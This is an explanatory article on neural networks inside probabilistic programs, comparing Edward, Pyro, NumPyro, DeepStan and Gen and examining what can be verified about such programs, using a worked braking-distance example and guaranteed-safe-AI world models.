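# Neural networks inside probabilistic programs and what can still be verified

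## What is a deep probabilistic program, and what could be proved about one?

A deep probabilistic program is a statistical model written as computer code that includes at least one neural network. The code makes random choices, and a user can condition those choices on data, which means fixing the measured parts and inferring what the unmeasured parts were probably like. In *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages*, Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel (2018) describe these languages as an attempt to combine the explicit uncertainty of probabilistic models with the accuracy of deep learning. They also point out that a network's parameters are as opaque inside a probabilistic program as outside one. This opacity matters most to anyone who wants to prove something about the program.

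### Sampling and conditioning

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra instructions. The first, sampling, draws a random value from a distribution. The second, conditioning, restricts the program to runs consistent with observed data. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) emphasizes conditioning because almost every programming language can already produce random numbers.

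Staton's lecture slides, *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, give the example of estimating the chance that a side leading a quick poll of 100 voters by 51 to 49 will win. The program draws a vote share v uniformly between 0 and 1, then draws 100 votes, each going to that side with probability v, and records whether v is above one half. The crudest way to condition on the poll is to run the program millions of times and discard every run whose votes don't match. The side wins in 58% of the remaining runs, not 51%. This method wastes most of the runs. Even if only the count has to match, about one run in a hundred survives, because a uniform vote share makes all 101 possible counts equally likely.

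The vote share here is a latent variable: a random quantity in the program that nobody observes and that has to come from inference. Its distribution before the poll is the prior. The probability of the poll result for a given vote share is the likelihood, and the distribution of the vote share once the poll is in is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(latent | data) = p(data | latent) · p(latent) / p(data)

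The denominator is usually hard to compute because it is the total probability of the data, summed or integrated over every value the latents could take. Van de Meent and colleagues give the example of a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to keep bots out. Conditioning that program on an image amounts to reading the image, but summing over all the strings that might have produced it takes time exponential in their length. A few models have an algebraic form that makes the sum or integral easy. For the rest, people use algorithms that approximate the posterior.

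### Neural networks as functions

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a neural network as a graph of simple operations that turns one list of real numbers into another. Typically an affine step (multiply the inputs by constants, add a constant) alternates with an activation function. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. His smallest example feeds 2x + 1 into a ReLU, giving max(0, 2x + 1), which is zero until x = −½ and then rises in a straight line. Every network of affine steps and ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces joined together, and with enough pieces these networks can approximate any continuous function.

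The multiplying constants are the network's weights. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit the data. Looking at the weights reveals very little about what the function does.

That limits what one can hope to prove. Albarghouthi notes that there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat, so one cannot prove that a network recognises cats correctly. One can still ask for a proof of a narrower property, such as that a robot controlled by a network never exceeds a speed limit.

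### The braking program

The following program models a car braking on a road of unknown slipperiness. It is small enough to solve by hand, and its distances are in arbitrary units.

```
z ~ Normal(0, 1)                     # slipperiness of the road
d = 1 + 2*ReLU(z) - ReLU(z - 1)      # stopping distance
y ~ Normal(d, 0.5)                   # sensor reading
hazard = (d > 4)
```

The tilde means "draw from", and Normal(d, 0.5) is a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation 0.5. The second line is the neural network, which has two ReLUs. Its weights are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, rather than learned by training.

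The network's output d, the stopping distance, is linear on each of three ranges of z. When z is at or below 0, both ReLUs output zero and d = 1. Between 0 and 1, only the first ReLU is nonzero, so d = 1 + 2z. Above 1, the second ReLU halves the slope, so d = z + 2. The stopping distance therefore exceeds 4 exactly when z exceeds 2. Since z is standard normal, this has probability 0.0228, or about 1 in 44.

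Suppose the sensor reads 3.5. No run will ever produce exactly 3.5, so we can't just discard the runs that don't match, but we can still use Bayes' rule. On each straight piece, the prior curve times the likelihood curve is a rescaled bell curve. For z above 1, it is 0.1451 times a normal density with mean 1.2 and variance 0.2. That density has 67.3% of its area above z = 1 and 3.68% above z = 2, and multiplying by 0.1451 gives 0.0976 and 0.00534. The piece between 0 and 1 adds 0.0217 to the total, and the piece below 0 adds practically nothing, so the denominator of Bayes' rule is 0.1192. The posterior probability that z is above 2 is therefore 0.00534 / 0.1192, or about 0.045.

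So the reading roughly doubles the probability of the hazard, even though 3.5 is on the safe side of 4. Ignoring the prior and putting a bell curve of width 0.5 around the reading would give 0.16, which is far too high because very slippery roads are rare in this program.

### Where a network can sit

In the braking program, the network is part of the likelihood because it stands between the latent z and the observation y. The variational autoencoder, a standard model of images, has the same layout. In the version that Baudart and colleagues work through, a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit depends on a handful of latent numbers, which a network called the decoder turns into a probability for each pixel. In a model that runs through time, a network can supply the transition, which takes the state at one moment and gives a distribution for the next. *Pyro* (Bingham, Chen and colleagues,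 2018), the paper that introduced the language of that name, rebuilds one such model, the deep Markov model, and trains it on digitised music.

A network can supply the prior instead. Staton's slides include programs that use a large language model as the distribution over text. One samples words from the language model and conditions on the rule that no word has more than five letters. The prior contains everything the network has learned about English, and the rule is one hand-written line.

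The division between prior and likelihood is partly a matter of convention. If we treat d rather than z as the latent variable in the braking program, the same two ReLUs define a prior on stopping distance. This prior puts half of its probability at exactly d = 1, because half of all draws of z are negative, and spreads the rest over all values above 1. Its support, the set of values to which it gives non-zero probability or density, is therefore every d ≥ 1.

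(A prior *on a network's weights* is something else. Baudart and colleagues also show a digit classifier whose weights are latent variables, so that inference produces a whole distribution over networks. The usual name for that is a Bayesian neural network.)

The remaining place for a network is the guide, a second program that approximates the posterior of the first. A guide for the braking program might take the reading y and return a mean and a spread for z. If the guide is a network, one round of training can cover every possible reading, and each new y then needs only a single pass through the network, which is called amortised inference. The variational autoencoder's encoder is a guide of this kind. It takes an image and returns a mean and a spread for the image's latent numbers. *Compiling Stan to Generative Probabilistic Languages and Extension to Deep Probabilistic Programming* (2018)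 adds networks to the statistical language Stan, allows them in both the model and the guide, and also uses the autoencoder as its example.

Unlike the other networks, a network in the guide is not part of the model, and this matters for proof. Deleting the guide from the braking program, or training it badly, would leave the probability that d exceeds 4 at 0.0228.

### Four claims behind one number

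Suppose an engineer runs the braking program with a guide and reports that, after a reading of 3.5, the chance of the hazard is below 0.04. That report could involve at least four claims, which people often confuse. Evidence for one gives very little support to the others.

One claim is only that the inference procedure is well defined. The usual way to fit a guide is to minimise its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior, which is the average, over draws from the guide, of the logarithm of the guide's density divided by the posterior's. If the guide can draw values that the posterior rules out, the ratio divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021) gives an example in which the model draws only positive values for a variable, while the guide draws from a normal distribution, which includes negative numbers. In the braking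 program a normal guide is fine, because z can be any real number. If the first line drew z from positive numbers only, the same guide would be unsound. The evidence needed is a check on the text of the two programs, without any data. The paper tests whether the guide and the conditioned model have the same support, though there are further conditions, such as differentiability.

Proving that the procedure is well defined doesn't show that the guide is close to the true posterior. After a reading of 3.5, the posterior for z has a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 0.13, but it isn't normal, because the creases in the network distort it. A normal guide with the same mean and variance puts the probability of the hazard at 0.032, while the true figure is 0.045. The guide therefore underestimates the probability in the tail, which is the part that matters for braking, by more than a quarter.

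The error is visible in this toy case because the exact answer is available. Normally it isn't, and the training score is a poor substitute. That score, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), equals log p(data) minus the divergence between the guide and the posterior, so its gap below log p(data) measures how wrong the guide is. For a reading of 3.5, log p(data) is log 0.1192, or about −2.13. In a realistic model log p(data) is unknown, so a rising ELBO shows that the fit is improving but not how much error remains.

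The claim that the model gives an event a probability below some limit is a mathematical statement about the program as written, and it doesn't depend on any guide. The braking program meets a limit of 0.04 before any reading, when the probability is 0.0228, but not after a reading of 3.5, when it is 0.045. So the engineer's report is false as a statement about the model, even though the procedure was sound and the guide's figure of 0.032 was under the limit.

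This claim needs a proof. In ten thousand runs of the program, the hazard would occur about 228 times, give or take 15 or so. That would give a decent estimate of the hazard's probability, but a certified bound is a proven upper or lower limit. With two ReLUs and one latent variable, the proof is the half-page of arithmetic above.

The program may also describe the world incorrectly. Suppose the slipperiness of real roads has a standard deviation of 1.5, not the 1 assumed in the program's first line. Before any reading, the hazard then occurs 9% of the time, four times as often as in the program, even though every step of the proof is still correct. Only measurements of roads, tyres and sensors can help here, and they rely on assumptions too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver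 having to step in. That suggests a low failure rate, but the rate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

### Why guaranteed safe AI needs such programs

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems in critical settings to come with quantitative guarantees, because tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states in that model's terms which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee of how far the system meets the specification, ideally as a proof that anyone can audit.

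The braking program could be a very small world model. "The probability that d exceeds 4 must stay below 0.03" would be its specification, and the calculation with the three straight pieces would be the verifier. The example has no AI system to verify. A fuller version would include a controller that sets the car's speed, and d would depend on that speed.

The verifier's results are proved only relative to the world model, so they may not hold in the real world. The paper acknowledges this and gives a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This guarantee can be weak over many steps. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.37.

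Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs a promising formalism for world models. Staton calls probabilistic programming languages "one good candidate" because he thinks a world model should be interpretable and able to include both physics and psychology. His example is a few lines of Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. The program draws a threshold distance between 4 and 7. When a pedestrian comes closer than that, the car brakes with a strength drawn from a narrow bell curve around 0.8. A road engineer could read those lines and object to one of them, which is hard to do with a matrix of weights.

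Staton next asks who writes the world model. People already build world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For models that involve the economy or the behaviour of human users, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written versions can be accurate enough, and expect machines to learn or write them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models among its research directions but concedes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that predict well and can be formally analysed, and that learning and verification should happen together.

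The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is also funding work on the languages, through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes teams assigned to define languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann insists that these languages must be able to express neural networks, because the systems that people want to verify contain them. She considers this more a practical difficulty than a conceptual one, since a network is only a continuous function. That seems right about writing a network down. The braking program's second line needed no special notation, and a network with a million ReLUs would fit the same grammar, but nobody could go through its straight pieces by hand.

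## How do Edward, Pyro, NumPyro and Gen combine networks with programs?

Edward, Pyro, NumPyro and Gen all let a programmer call a neural network from inside a probabilistic model. They differ in how much one can learn about a program without running it: which random choices it can make, how those choices depend on each other, and what computation connects them. Proving something about every possible run requires this information. Edward kept nearly all of it, Pyro lost much of it in exchange for convenience, and the newest compilers recover some.

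### Edward puts everything on a graph

*Deep Probabilistic Programming* (Tran, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) describes Edward, a language that runs on Google's TensorFlow library. In TensorFlow programs of that period, the Python code first built a graph, with operations as nodes and arrays of numbers passing between them, and TensorFlow then ran the graph. Edward adds random variables to the graph, each with one method for drawing a sample and another for computing a log density. The operations of a neural network are also nodes, so the braking program would be a single graph with a node for z, the two ReLUs and their weights, and a node for y.

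The whole graph exists before the program draws any numbers, so software can search it and simplify the model by algebra. Some pairs of prior and likelihood are conjugate, meaning that their forms match and the posterior has a known formula. Tran and colleagues explain how a search could find these pairs and use them to derive exact inference, but they were still developing the algorithms. The search would find nothing useful in the braking program because a ReLU between z and y breaks the conjugacy.

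Edward allows random branches, and even arrays of random length, as long as the programmer writes them as graph operations rather than ordinary Python. The graph then separates dependencies that hold in every run from those that hold only in some. Pyro's developers later listed Edward as a system with static control flow, which slightly understates what it can do.

### From graphs to traces

*Simple, Distributed, and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming* (Tran, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) describes Edward2, in which a model is a Python function. One example is a guide that flips a coin and uses an ordinary `if` to choose which of two neural networks to run. The networks' outputs can have different shapes. Programmers can build a TensorFlow graph or run the code directly, and the paper uses direct execution to implement a recursive sampling algorithm that is hard to express as a graph.

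Without a graph to inspect, an inference algorithm has to track the program as it runs, usually by tracing. The core of tracing in Edward2 is ten lines of code. Whenever the program is about to draw a random variable, it calls a function supplied by the inference algorithm. That function can record the draw, replace it with a chosen value, or add its log density to a running total.

A run of the braking program might draw z = 1.2, from which the network computes a stopping distance of 3.2, and then draw a sensor reading y = 3.1. The trace of this run has two named entries, z and y. Its score is the log density of 1.2 under the prior plus the log density of 3.1 under a bell curve centred on 3.2, about −1.9 in total. The network contributes only the number 3.2 to this calculation, and the trace doesn't contain the network's slope, the crease at z = 1, or what the stopping distance would have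 been at z = 2.

Edward2 also pairs a model's variables with its guide's variables by name while both programs run. The original Edward paired nodes in a graph before anything ran.

Two other libraries from the same years run on PyTorch, which executes Python code directly. Bingham and colleagues describe ProbTorch as focused on deep generative models and new training objectives. Their own language, Pyro, is more general. A Pyro model is a Python function with two extra instructions: `sample` draws a named random variable, and `param` registers a number that training may change, such as a network weight. Everything else is ordinary Python, including loops, conditionals and recursion, so earlier draws can determine whether a latent variable exists.

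Pyro implements these two instructions with effect handlers, which are pieces of code that intercept an instruction and determine what it does each time it runs. One handler records each draw, another sets a named variable to an observed value, and programmers can nest them. Users can therefore simulate, condition or score a model without changing its code.

### An autoencoder in Pyro, line by line

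The example that opens the Pyro paper is a variational autoencoder for black-and-white images. In the notation of the braking program, its model and guide look like this:

```
model():
    z ~ Normal(0, 1), 20 times       # latent code
    p = sigmoid(z*W + b)             # one probability per pixel
    x ~ Bernoulli(p)                 # the pixels

guide(x):
    m, s = encoder(x)                # a neural network
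    z ~ Normal(m, s)
```

The model first draws 20 latent numbers from standard bell curves. The next line is the decoder, a single-layer network that multiplies these numbers by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and maps each result to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. The last line draws each pixel as white or black with the probability the decoder computed for it. Pyro's `param` instruction registers W and b so that training can adjust them.

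The guide draws z from a distribution whose means and spreads the encoder returns for an image. The shared name z links the guide to the model. Pyro requires the guide to accept the same inputs as the model and to have a `sample` instruction for every latent variable, but places no other restrictions on it. These rules don't guarantee that the guide and the model draw z from distributions with the same support.

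Next, a one-line function conditions the model by wrapping it in a handler. When a run reaches the variable x, the handler supplies a real image, and the run scores that image.

Training then needs something to maximise, and Pyro's standard choice is the ELBO. For a model p and a guide q, its definition is:

ELBO = E[ log p(x, z) − log q(z | x) ], with z drawn from q(z | x)

Here E is the average over draws, and p(x, z) is the prior density of z times the likelihood of x. Since p(x, z) also equals p(x) times the posterior p(z | x), the ELBO equals log p(x) minus the guide's divergence from the posterior, as before. That divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed log p(x), the log of the "evidence". This definition is useful because it avoids the denominator of Bayes' rule. Both terms inside the brackets are scores of traces.

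In each training step, Pyro runs the guide on a batch of images and records the values of z and their log density. It then runs the conditioned model with the same values of z and records its log density. Subtracting the guide's log density from the model's gives an estimate of the ELBO from one draw per image. PyTorch computes how this estimate would change with each weight, and the Adam optimiser adjusts the weights of both the encoder and the decoder slightly in the direction that raises it. To let this calculation pass through the random draw, the software can write z as m + s·noise, which is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs. Whether such gradient estimates are right on average depends on conditions that need their own proof.

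In the braking program, the normal guide underestimates the hazard by more than a quarter, even though its ELBO of about −2.15 is only 0.02 below log p(data), the maximum possible. The ELBO barely reflects this error because it averages over the guide's own draws, and few of those land in the tail.

### Pyro's published tests

Bingham and colleagues measured how much time the handlers add by training an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits in both Pyro and plain PyTorch. With 400 hidden units per layer, one update took 3.8 milliseconds in PyTorch and 6.8 in Pyro. With 2,000 hidden units, the times were 7.7 and 10.1. The overhead was 3.0 milliseconds for the smaller network and 2.4 for the larger one, so it matters less as the network grows.

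Their rebuilt deep Markov model of music reached a test ELBO of −6.87, against −6.93 in the original paper. They then made the guide more flexible with inverse autoregressive flows, which are invertible network layers that turn a bell curve into other shapes. One flow raised the ELBO to −6.82 and two raised it to −6.80, with a few extra lines of code. Because training adjusts the model along with the guide, the higher ELBO could reflect a better approximation, a better model of the music, or both.

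### What free Python gives up

Suppose a driver pumps the brakes until the car stops, and a network predicts the grip at each speed:

```
while speed > 0:
    grip ~ Normal(network(speed), 0.1)
    speed = speed - grip
```

Pyro accepts a program like this, in which the number of latent variables differs from run to run and has no upper limit. A trace lists only the variables drawn in a single run. Proving that the car nearly always stops within ten pumps requires reasoning about a Python loop whose exit depends on a network's output.

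If the programmer fixes the loop at ten steps, the model becomes a finite formula containing ten copies of the network. It can no longer represent a driver who needs an eleventh pump. But all the random choices and the operations between them can now be listed, which gives an analysis a starting point, although the analysis may still take far too much computation.

Many Pyro models have the same structure on every run, although Pyro allows it to vary. The autoencoder above draws the same variables in the same order every time, so a single trace shows its full structure. But the trace alone can't confirm this, so someone has to check the Python code.

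### NumPyro keeps the interface and changes the engine

In *Composable Effects for Flexible and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming in NumPyro*, Phan, Pradhan and Jankowiak (2019) moved Pyro's interface onto JAX, another Google library. JAX runs a Python function on placeholder values, records the array operations the function performs, and compiles them for fast hardware. The record, called a jaxpr, has fixed types and only a few kinds of branch and loop. As in Edward, a tool can read a complete description of the computation before any numbers go in.

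JAX works best with pure functions, whose output depends only on their input. A hidden random number generator would break that rule, so JAX functions take an explicit random key, and NumPyro has a handler that splits the key and distributes the pieces. JAX also can't record the recursion in the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard method for drawing from a posterior, so Phan and colleagues rewrote it as a loop. On a small sequence model, each basic step of the sampler then ran about 340 times faster than in Pyro and 6 times faster than in Stan. On a dataset of more than half a million points, where both NumPyro and Pyro could use a graphics processor, NumPyro was about twice as fast as Pyro.

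The handlers run in Python, outside JAX, and the connection between the two is fragile. *Handling JAX* (Ebresafe, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that NumPyro users have to replace JAX's branches and one of its loops with NumPyro's special versions, and that there is no version of `while`. NumPyro raises an error for nested loops and for branches whose two sides draw from different families of distributions. Oryx, another JAX library, leaves a latent variable inside a branch out of the model's density and returns wrong results without a warning. For verification this is worse than an error, because a correct proof about the program's text would describe a different model from the one that produced the results.

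Their remedy, a library called effecax, translates the handlers into ordinary JAX operations before anything runs. They proved in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the translation preserves what a program computes. The theorem covers a core version of the language and does not verify anything about the networks in a model. A handler outside a loop must either resume the computation exactly once, as its last step, or abort it. The slowdown is usually small, but for a Bayesian neural network, 100,000 evaluations of the density took 11.5 seconds with effecax and 9.0 with either NumPyro or hand-written code.

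### Stan with networks added

Stan, which is popular with statisticians, is more restrictive. A Stan program specifies a log density for its parameters and data, but doesn't have to describe how to generate either. In *Extending Stan for Deep Probabilistic Programming*, Baudart, Burroni and colleagues (2018) found that translating Stan programs into Pyro line by line fails. Of 502 official example models, 61% leave out the prior for at least one parameter, so a Pyro program would have no distribution to sample that parameter from.

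The compiler turns a Stan model into a program that first draws every parameter uniformly from its declared range. A parameter that can be any real number gets a constant density instead, which cancels later. The program then treats each line of the Stan model as an observation that makes the current run more or less probable. For a biased coin, it draws the bias uniformly between 0 and 1, then weights the run by the bias's prior density and by the probability of the coin flips given that bias. The paper proves that the translated program yields the same distribution as the original.

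Stan's declarations are useful for analysis because they include each parameter's range. A programmer has to declare, for example, that a probability lies between 0 and 1 or that a length is positive. The compiler also works out the sizes of arrays. The extended language, DeepStan, imports its networks from PyTorch. The correctness proof covers ordinary Stan programs, but not the inside of an imported network.

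Users can also avoid writing a guide. *Automatic Guide Generation for Stan via NumPyro* (2021) compiles Stan to NumPyro, which can construct guides automatically, and compares these guides with Stan's two built-in approximations on 43 benchmarks. The NumPyro guides offer other trade-offs between complexity and accuracy.

### Gen gives every model the same interface

Gen, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that dates from 2019, treats a model as an object with a fixed set of operations, called a generative function. Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*, describe the interface as it works in GenJAX, the version of Gen that runs on JAX. For the braking program, the main operations would do the following:

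- `simulate` runs the program and returns a trace along with its density.
- `assess` takes a complete trace, such as z = 1.2 and y = 3.1, and returns its density.
- `generate` takes some of the values and fills in the rest. With y fixed at 3.5, it might draw z = 1.2 from the prior and return a weight of 0.67, which is the density of a 3.5 reading when the stopping distance is 3.2.
- `update` edits a trace. Changing z from 1.2 to 2.1 in that last trace multiplies its density by about 0.13.

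Users build inference algorithms out of these operations. A generative function offers the same operations whether or not it contains a network, so the same algorithm can use either kind. Correctness can also be proved piece by piece. For a small core language, Becker and colleagues show that `simulate` draws from the program's distribution and that both `simulate` and `assess` return the correct density.

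GenJAX uses handlers much as Pyro does, but only while JAX is recording the program. The finished recording contains no handlers, only a flat list of array operations and two special instructions, one for drawing from a distribution and one for computing a log density. The compiler replaces the draws with calls to a random number generator last, because if it inserted the random keys first and then made a thousand parallel copies of the program, all the copies would draw the same numbers. The paper includes a proof that its method of making parallel copies produces independent draws.

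In the core language, a program's type lists the name and type of every random choice the program makes, so the latent variables can be identified without running it. This makes programs less flexible than in Pyro. GenJAX requires the length of every loop at compile time, so the brake-pumping program would need a maximum number of pumps. At a random branch, GenJAX runs both sides and keeps the result it needs. If the two sides draw different variables, it fills the gaps with a marker for undefined numbers, a feature that the formal model leaves out.

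GenJAX seems to run about as fast as hand-written JAX. On a coin-flipping model, GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds, hand-written JAX 0.105 and NumPyro 0.151. The two larger case studies, which involve tracking a robot with simulated laser measurements and running Conway's Game of Life backwards, don't contain neural networks. But in *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference*, Becker, Lew and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier extension of Gen on deep generative models and found little overhead compared with hand-written code.

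Compiled this way, the braking program would be a list of about a dozen operations that explicitly includes both ReLUs and all their weights. That's a big improvement on a trace, but the list doesn't by itself bound what the operations can output.

### Language models as distributions

A large language model fits easily into such a program because it supports both basic operations of a generative function, sampling a text and scoring one exactly. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. The Edward2 paper includes a similar model, the Image Transformer, which predicts an image piece by piece. It is written as a scoring function because a computer can score all the pixels of a known image in parallel but has to sample them one after another.

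Conditioning is harder. Staton's slides give the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. Deleting the long words at each step and sampling from what is left gives the wrong distribution. Suppose a two-word text starts with "we" or "the" with equal probability, and that short words have 90% of the probability after "we" but only 30% after "the". Among texts that obey the rule, "we" should come first 75% of the time (0.45 out of 0.60), but deleting long words leaves it at 50%. Weighting each text by the share of probability left after the deletions, 0.9 or 0.3 here, and resampling texts in proportion to their weights corrects this. `generate` returns weights of this kind. Becker and colleagues list controlling language models while they run as one application of languages like Gen.

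Part of this can be proved without looking inside the network. If the program deletes every long word, no output will contain one, whatever the language model's weights are. The same method works for any rule that a few lines of code can check. It doesn't work for the probability that a text is true or polite, because no line of the program defines those words. Even the probability that an unrestricted text would obey the five-letter rule is infeasible to calculate exactly for long texts, because the number of possible texts to sum over grows exponentially with length.

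### The state of the tools in 2026

Pyro's development has slowed. The project began at Uber, joined the Linux Foundation's AI projects in January 2019 and reached version 1.0 that November, according to LF AI & Data's *Pyro 1.0 Has Arrived!* (2019). According to Pyro's own description, community contributors maintain it, including a team at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. The newest release listed on the *pyro-ppl* page of piwheels, a package index for small computers, is version 1.9.1 from June 2024.

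NumPyro appears to be more actively developed. The Python Package Index lists version 0.22.0, with a warning that active development may bring bugs and interface changes. According to the same page, users moving from Pyro need to rewrite their PyTorch networks for JAX. Version 0.19.0 added support for Equinox, a JAX library for building networks, according to release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms.

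Much of the new research is about compiled designs. The GenJAX paper appeared in January 2026 at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. *A Design Proposal for GraPPL* (2026), presented at a workshop there, would keep Gen's traces and interface while giving programmers direct control over a graphics processor's memory. *Handling JAX* followed in November. Work also continues on programs with fewer restrictions. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) analyses programs before they run, looking for structure in those with the kind of open-ended loop that GenJAX rules out.

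## What can be checked when a network does the inference?

Some basic properties of a guide don't depend on its learned weights. Suppose a guide for the braking program feeds the sensor reading into a network and draws z from a normal distribution with the mean and spread that the network returns. A normal distribution with positive spread gives non-zero density to every real number, so the guide's support is the whole real line whatever the weights are. The only check needed on the network is that the spread is positive, and computing the spread with an exponential function as the last step ensures this.

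### Opposite support conditions

Variational training breaks down if the guide can draw a value that the posterior rules out, so the guide's support has to lie inside the posterior's.

Importance sampling needs the reverse, that the posterior's support lies inside the guide's. It draws values of z from the guide and weights each one by the program's density for that z and the observed reading, divided by the guide's density for z. The estimated probability of the hazard is the share of the total weight that belongs to draws above 2. A value that the guide never draws can't contribute to this estimate, even if the posterior allows it.

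For example, suppose a guide draws z uniformly between 0 and 2. The program allows any real z, so the divergence is finite and training is well defined. But the hazard requires z above 2, so the guide gives it probability zero, and weighting the samples cannot change that.

*Variational Program Inference* (Harik and Shazeer, 2010) shows that when a guide misses some values, averaging the weights gives only a lower bound on the probability of the data. A similar average gives a lower bound on the joint probability of the hypothesis and the data. The posterior probability is the joint probability divided by the probability of the data, so dividing one bound by the other can give an estimate that is too high or too low. After a reading of 3.5, the exact probability of a hazard is 0.045. The guide that covers only 0 to 2 gives 0, and a guide that covers only values above 1 gives 0.00534 / 0.0976,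 or 0.055.

Some guides are trained on simulated pairs of latents and data instead of with the ELBO. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) explains that this method, neural posterior estimation, minimises the divergence of the posterior from the guide. The ELBO uses the divergence in the opposite direction. With the direction reversed, the guide has to cover the posterior, as a proposal does in importance sampling.

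### A bug in one of Pyro's own examples

Lee, Yu and colleagues, in *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, found a support error in the Bayesian regression example on Pyro's website. The example fits a line to some points, and sigma is the spread of the points around the line:

```
model:   sigma ~ Uniform(0, 10)
         y ~ Normal(line, sigma)

guide:   sigma ~ Normal(loc, 0.05)
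```

The guide can draw a negative sigma, which the model rules out, so the divergence is undefined. The example still mostly gives reasonable results. Training starts with loc at 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so a negative draw would be more than 20 standard deviations below the mean. When Lee and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 0.4, the program sometimes crashed. At that setting, with loc still at 1, about one draw in 160 would be negative.

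If the guide also draws sigma uniformly from 0 to 10, the supports match, but the divergence is still infinite because sigma can get arbitrarily close to zero. If a data point lies at a distance of 1 from the line, its log density includes the term −1/(2·sigma²), which is −50 when sigma is 0.1, −5,000 at 0.01 and −500,000 at 0.001. Each tenfold drop in sigma makes such draws ten times rarer but the term a hundred times larger in magnitude, so its average is infinite. The divergence is infinite for the same reason if both programs draw sigma from a normal distribution and the model uses its absolute value.

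Drawing the logarithm of sigma from a normal distribution in both programs would work, because tiny values of sigma then become rare fast enough for the average of 1/sigma² to be finite. Lee and colleagues give a sufficient condition of this kind for programs built from normal distributions. The condition limits how fast the means, the spreads and the inverses of the spreads can grow as the draws get larger. They designed an automatic check for it but did not implement the check.

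### What the Pyro analyser reads

The tool they did implement checks only supports. It reads a Pyro model and its guide without running them and records the name, distribution and tensor shape of every random variable. (A tensor is a multidimensional array.) Pyro programs often create names inside loops, such as x_1_1 up to x_N_M. The tool stores these names as a rectangle of indices with sides N and M, so it can analyse the loops without unrolling them. It accepts the model and guide if their records match.

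Lee and colleagues tried the tool on eight examples from Pyro's website, and it verified six. One of the two rejections was the regression bug. The other was a topic model in which a variable has a continuous distribution in the model but is fixed at a single point in the guide, so the usual divergence between the two is not meaningful. That example was a valid implementation of a different algorithm, variational expectation-maximisation, which used Pyro's inference engine as an optimiser. On Pyro's test suite, the tool verified 31 of 39 cases and crashed on the other eight, seven of them because of the same looping feature. Pyro's repository listed two of the 31 as invalid, but inspection showed that they were valid.

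The slowest example was Attend-Infer-Repeat, a model that finds and identifies several objects in one image. Its guide has about six million parameters, and the analysis took 4.1 seconds. The running time appears to depend more on loops than on network size. A semi-supervised autoencoder with 844,000 parameters and no loops took 0.013 seconds, while the deep Markov model, with 594,000 parameters and three loops, took 0.54 seconds.

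The tool tracks the shapes of the weight matrices but not their values, so Attend-Infer-Repeat would also pass with random weights. The check can prevent a meaningless training run, but passing it doesn't show that the guide is any good.

### Support as a type

*Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* builds the support check into a programming language. The model and the guide run side by side and exchange messages. The guide sends a value for each latent variable the model reaches, and at each branch the model sends back which side it took. A guide type is the protocol for these messages.

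The paper's example is a model that draws a positive number x, stops if x is below 2, and otherwise draws a number y between 0 and 1. Its type amounts to "send a positive number, receive a choice, then either stop or send a number between 0 and 1". A guide that draws x from a Poisson distribution breaks the protocol because it produces only whole numbers. A guide that skips y whenever x exceeds 10 also breaks it. The compiler works out the types automatically in a few milliseconds. The paper proves that a model and a guide that follow the same protocol have the same support, which satisfies both opposite conditions above.

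The method also covers recursion and branches that determine which variables exist, so it could describe the brake-pumping program, which has no limit on the number of pumps. Each round would be a choice to continue or stop, followed by a real number for the grip. The network that predicts the grip would not appear in the type. For variational inference, though, the guarantee is only partial, as the repaired regression example shows.

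### Gradients that are right on average

Training can also go wrong even when the objective is finite, because training follows estimates of the gradient. If those estimates are wrong on average, the parameters settle on the wrong values or never change.

Two estimators are common. The pathwise estimator writes each draw as m + s·noise and differentiates through the program. Its estimates vary little, but it assumes that the program's density has no jumps. The score estimator differentiates only the guide's log density at each draw. It also works when the model's density has jumps, but its estimates vary much more.

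In a small program from Lee and colleagues, a jump in the density leads the pathwise estimator to the wrong answer. The program draws v from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. It then draws a sensor reading from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at 1 if v is positive and at −2 otherwise. The observed reading is 0, and the guide draws v from Normal(θ, 1). Positive values of v make this reading more likely, and the ELBO peaks at θ = 2.0. On either side of v = 0, small changes in v have no effect on the reading's density. The pathwise estimator accounts for these flat regions but not the jump between them, so it takes θ to 0, the mean of the prior.

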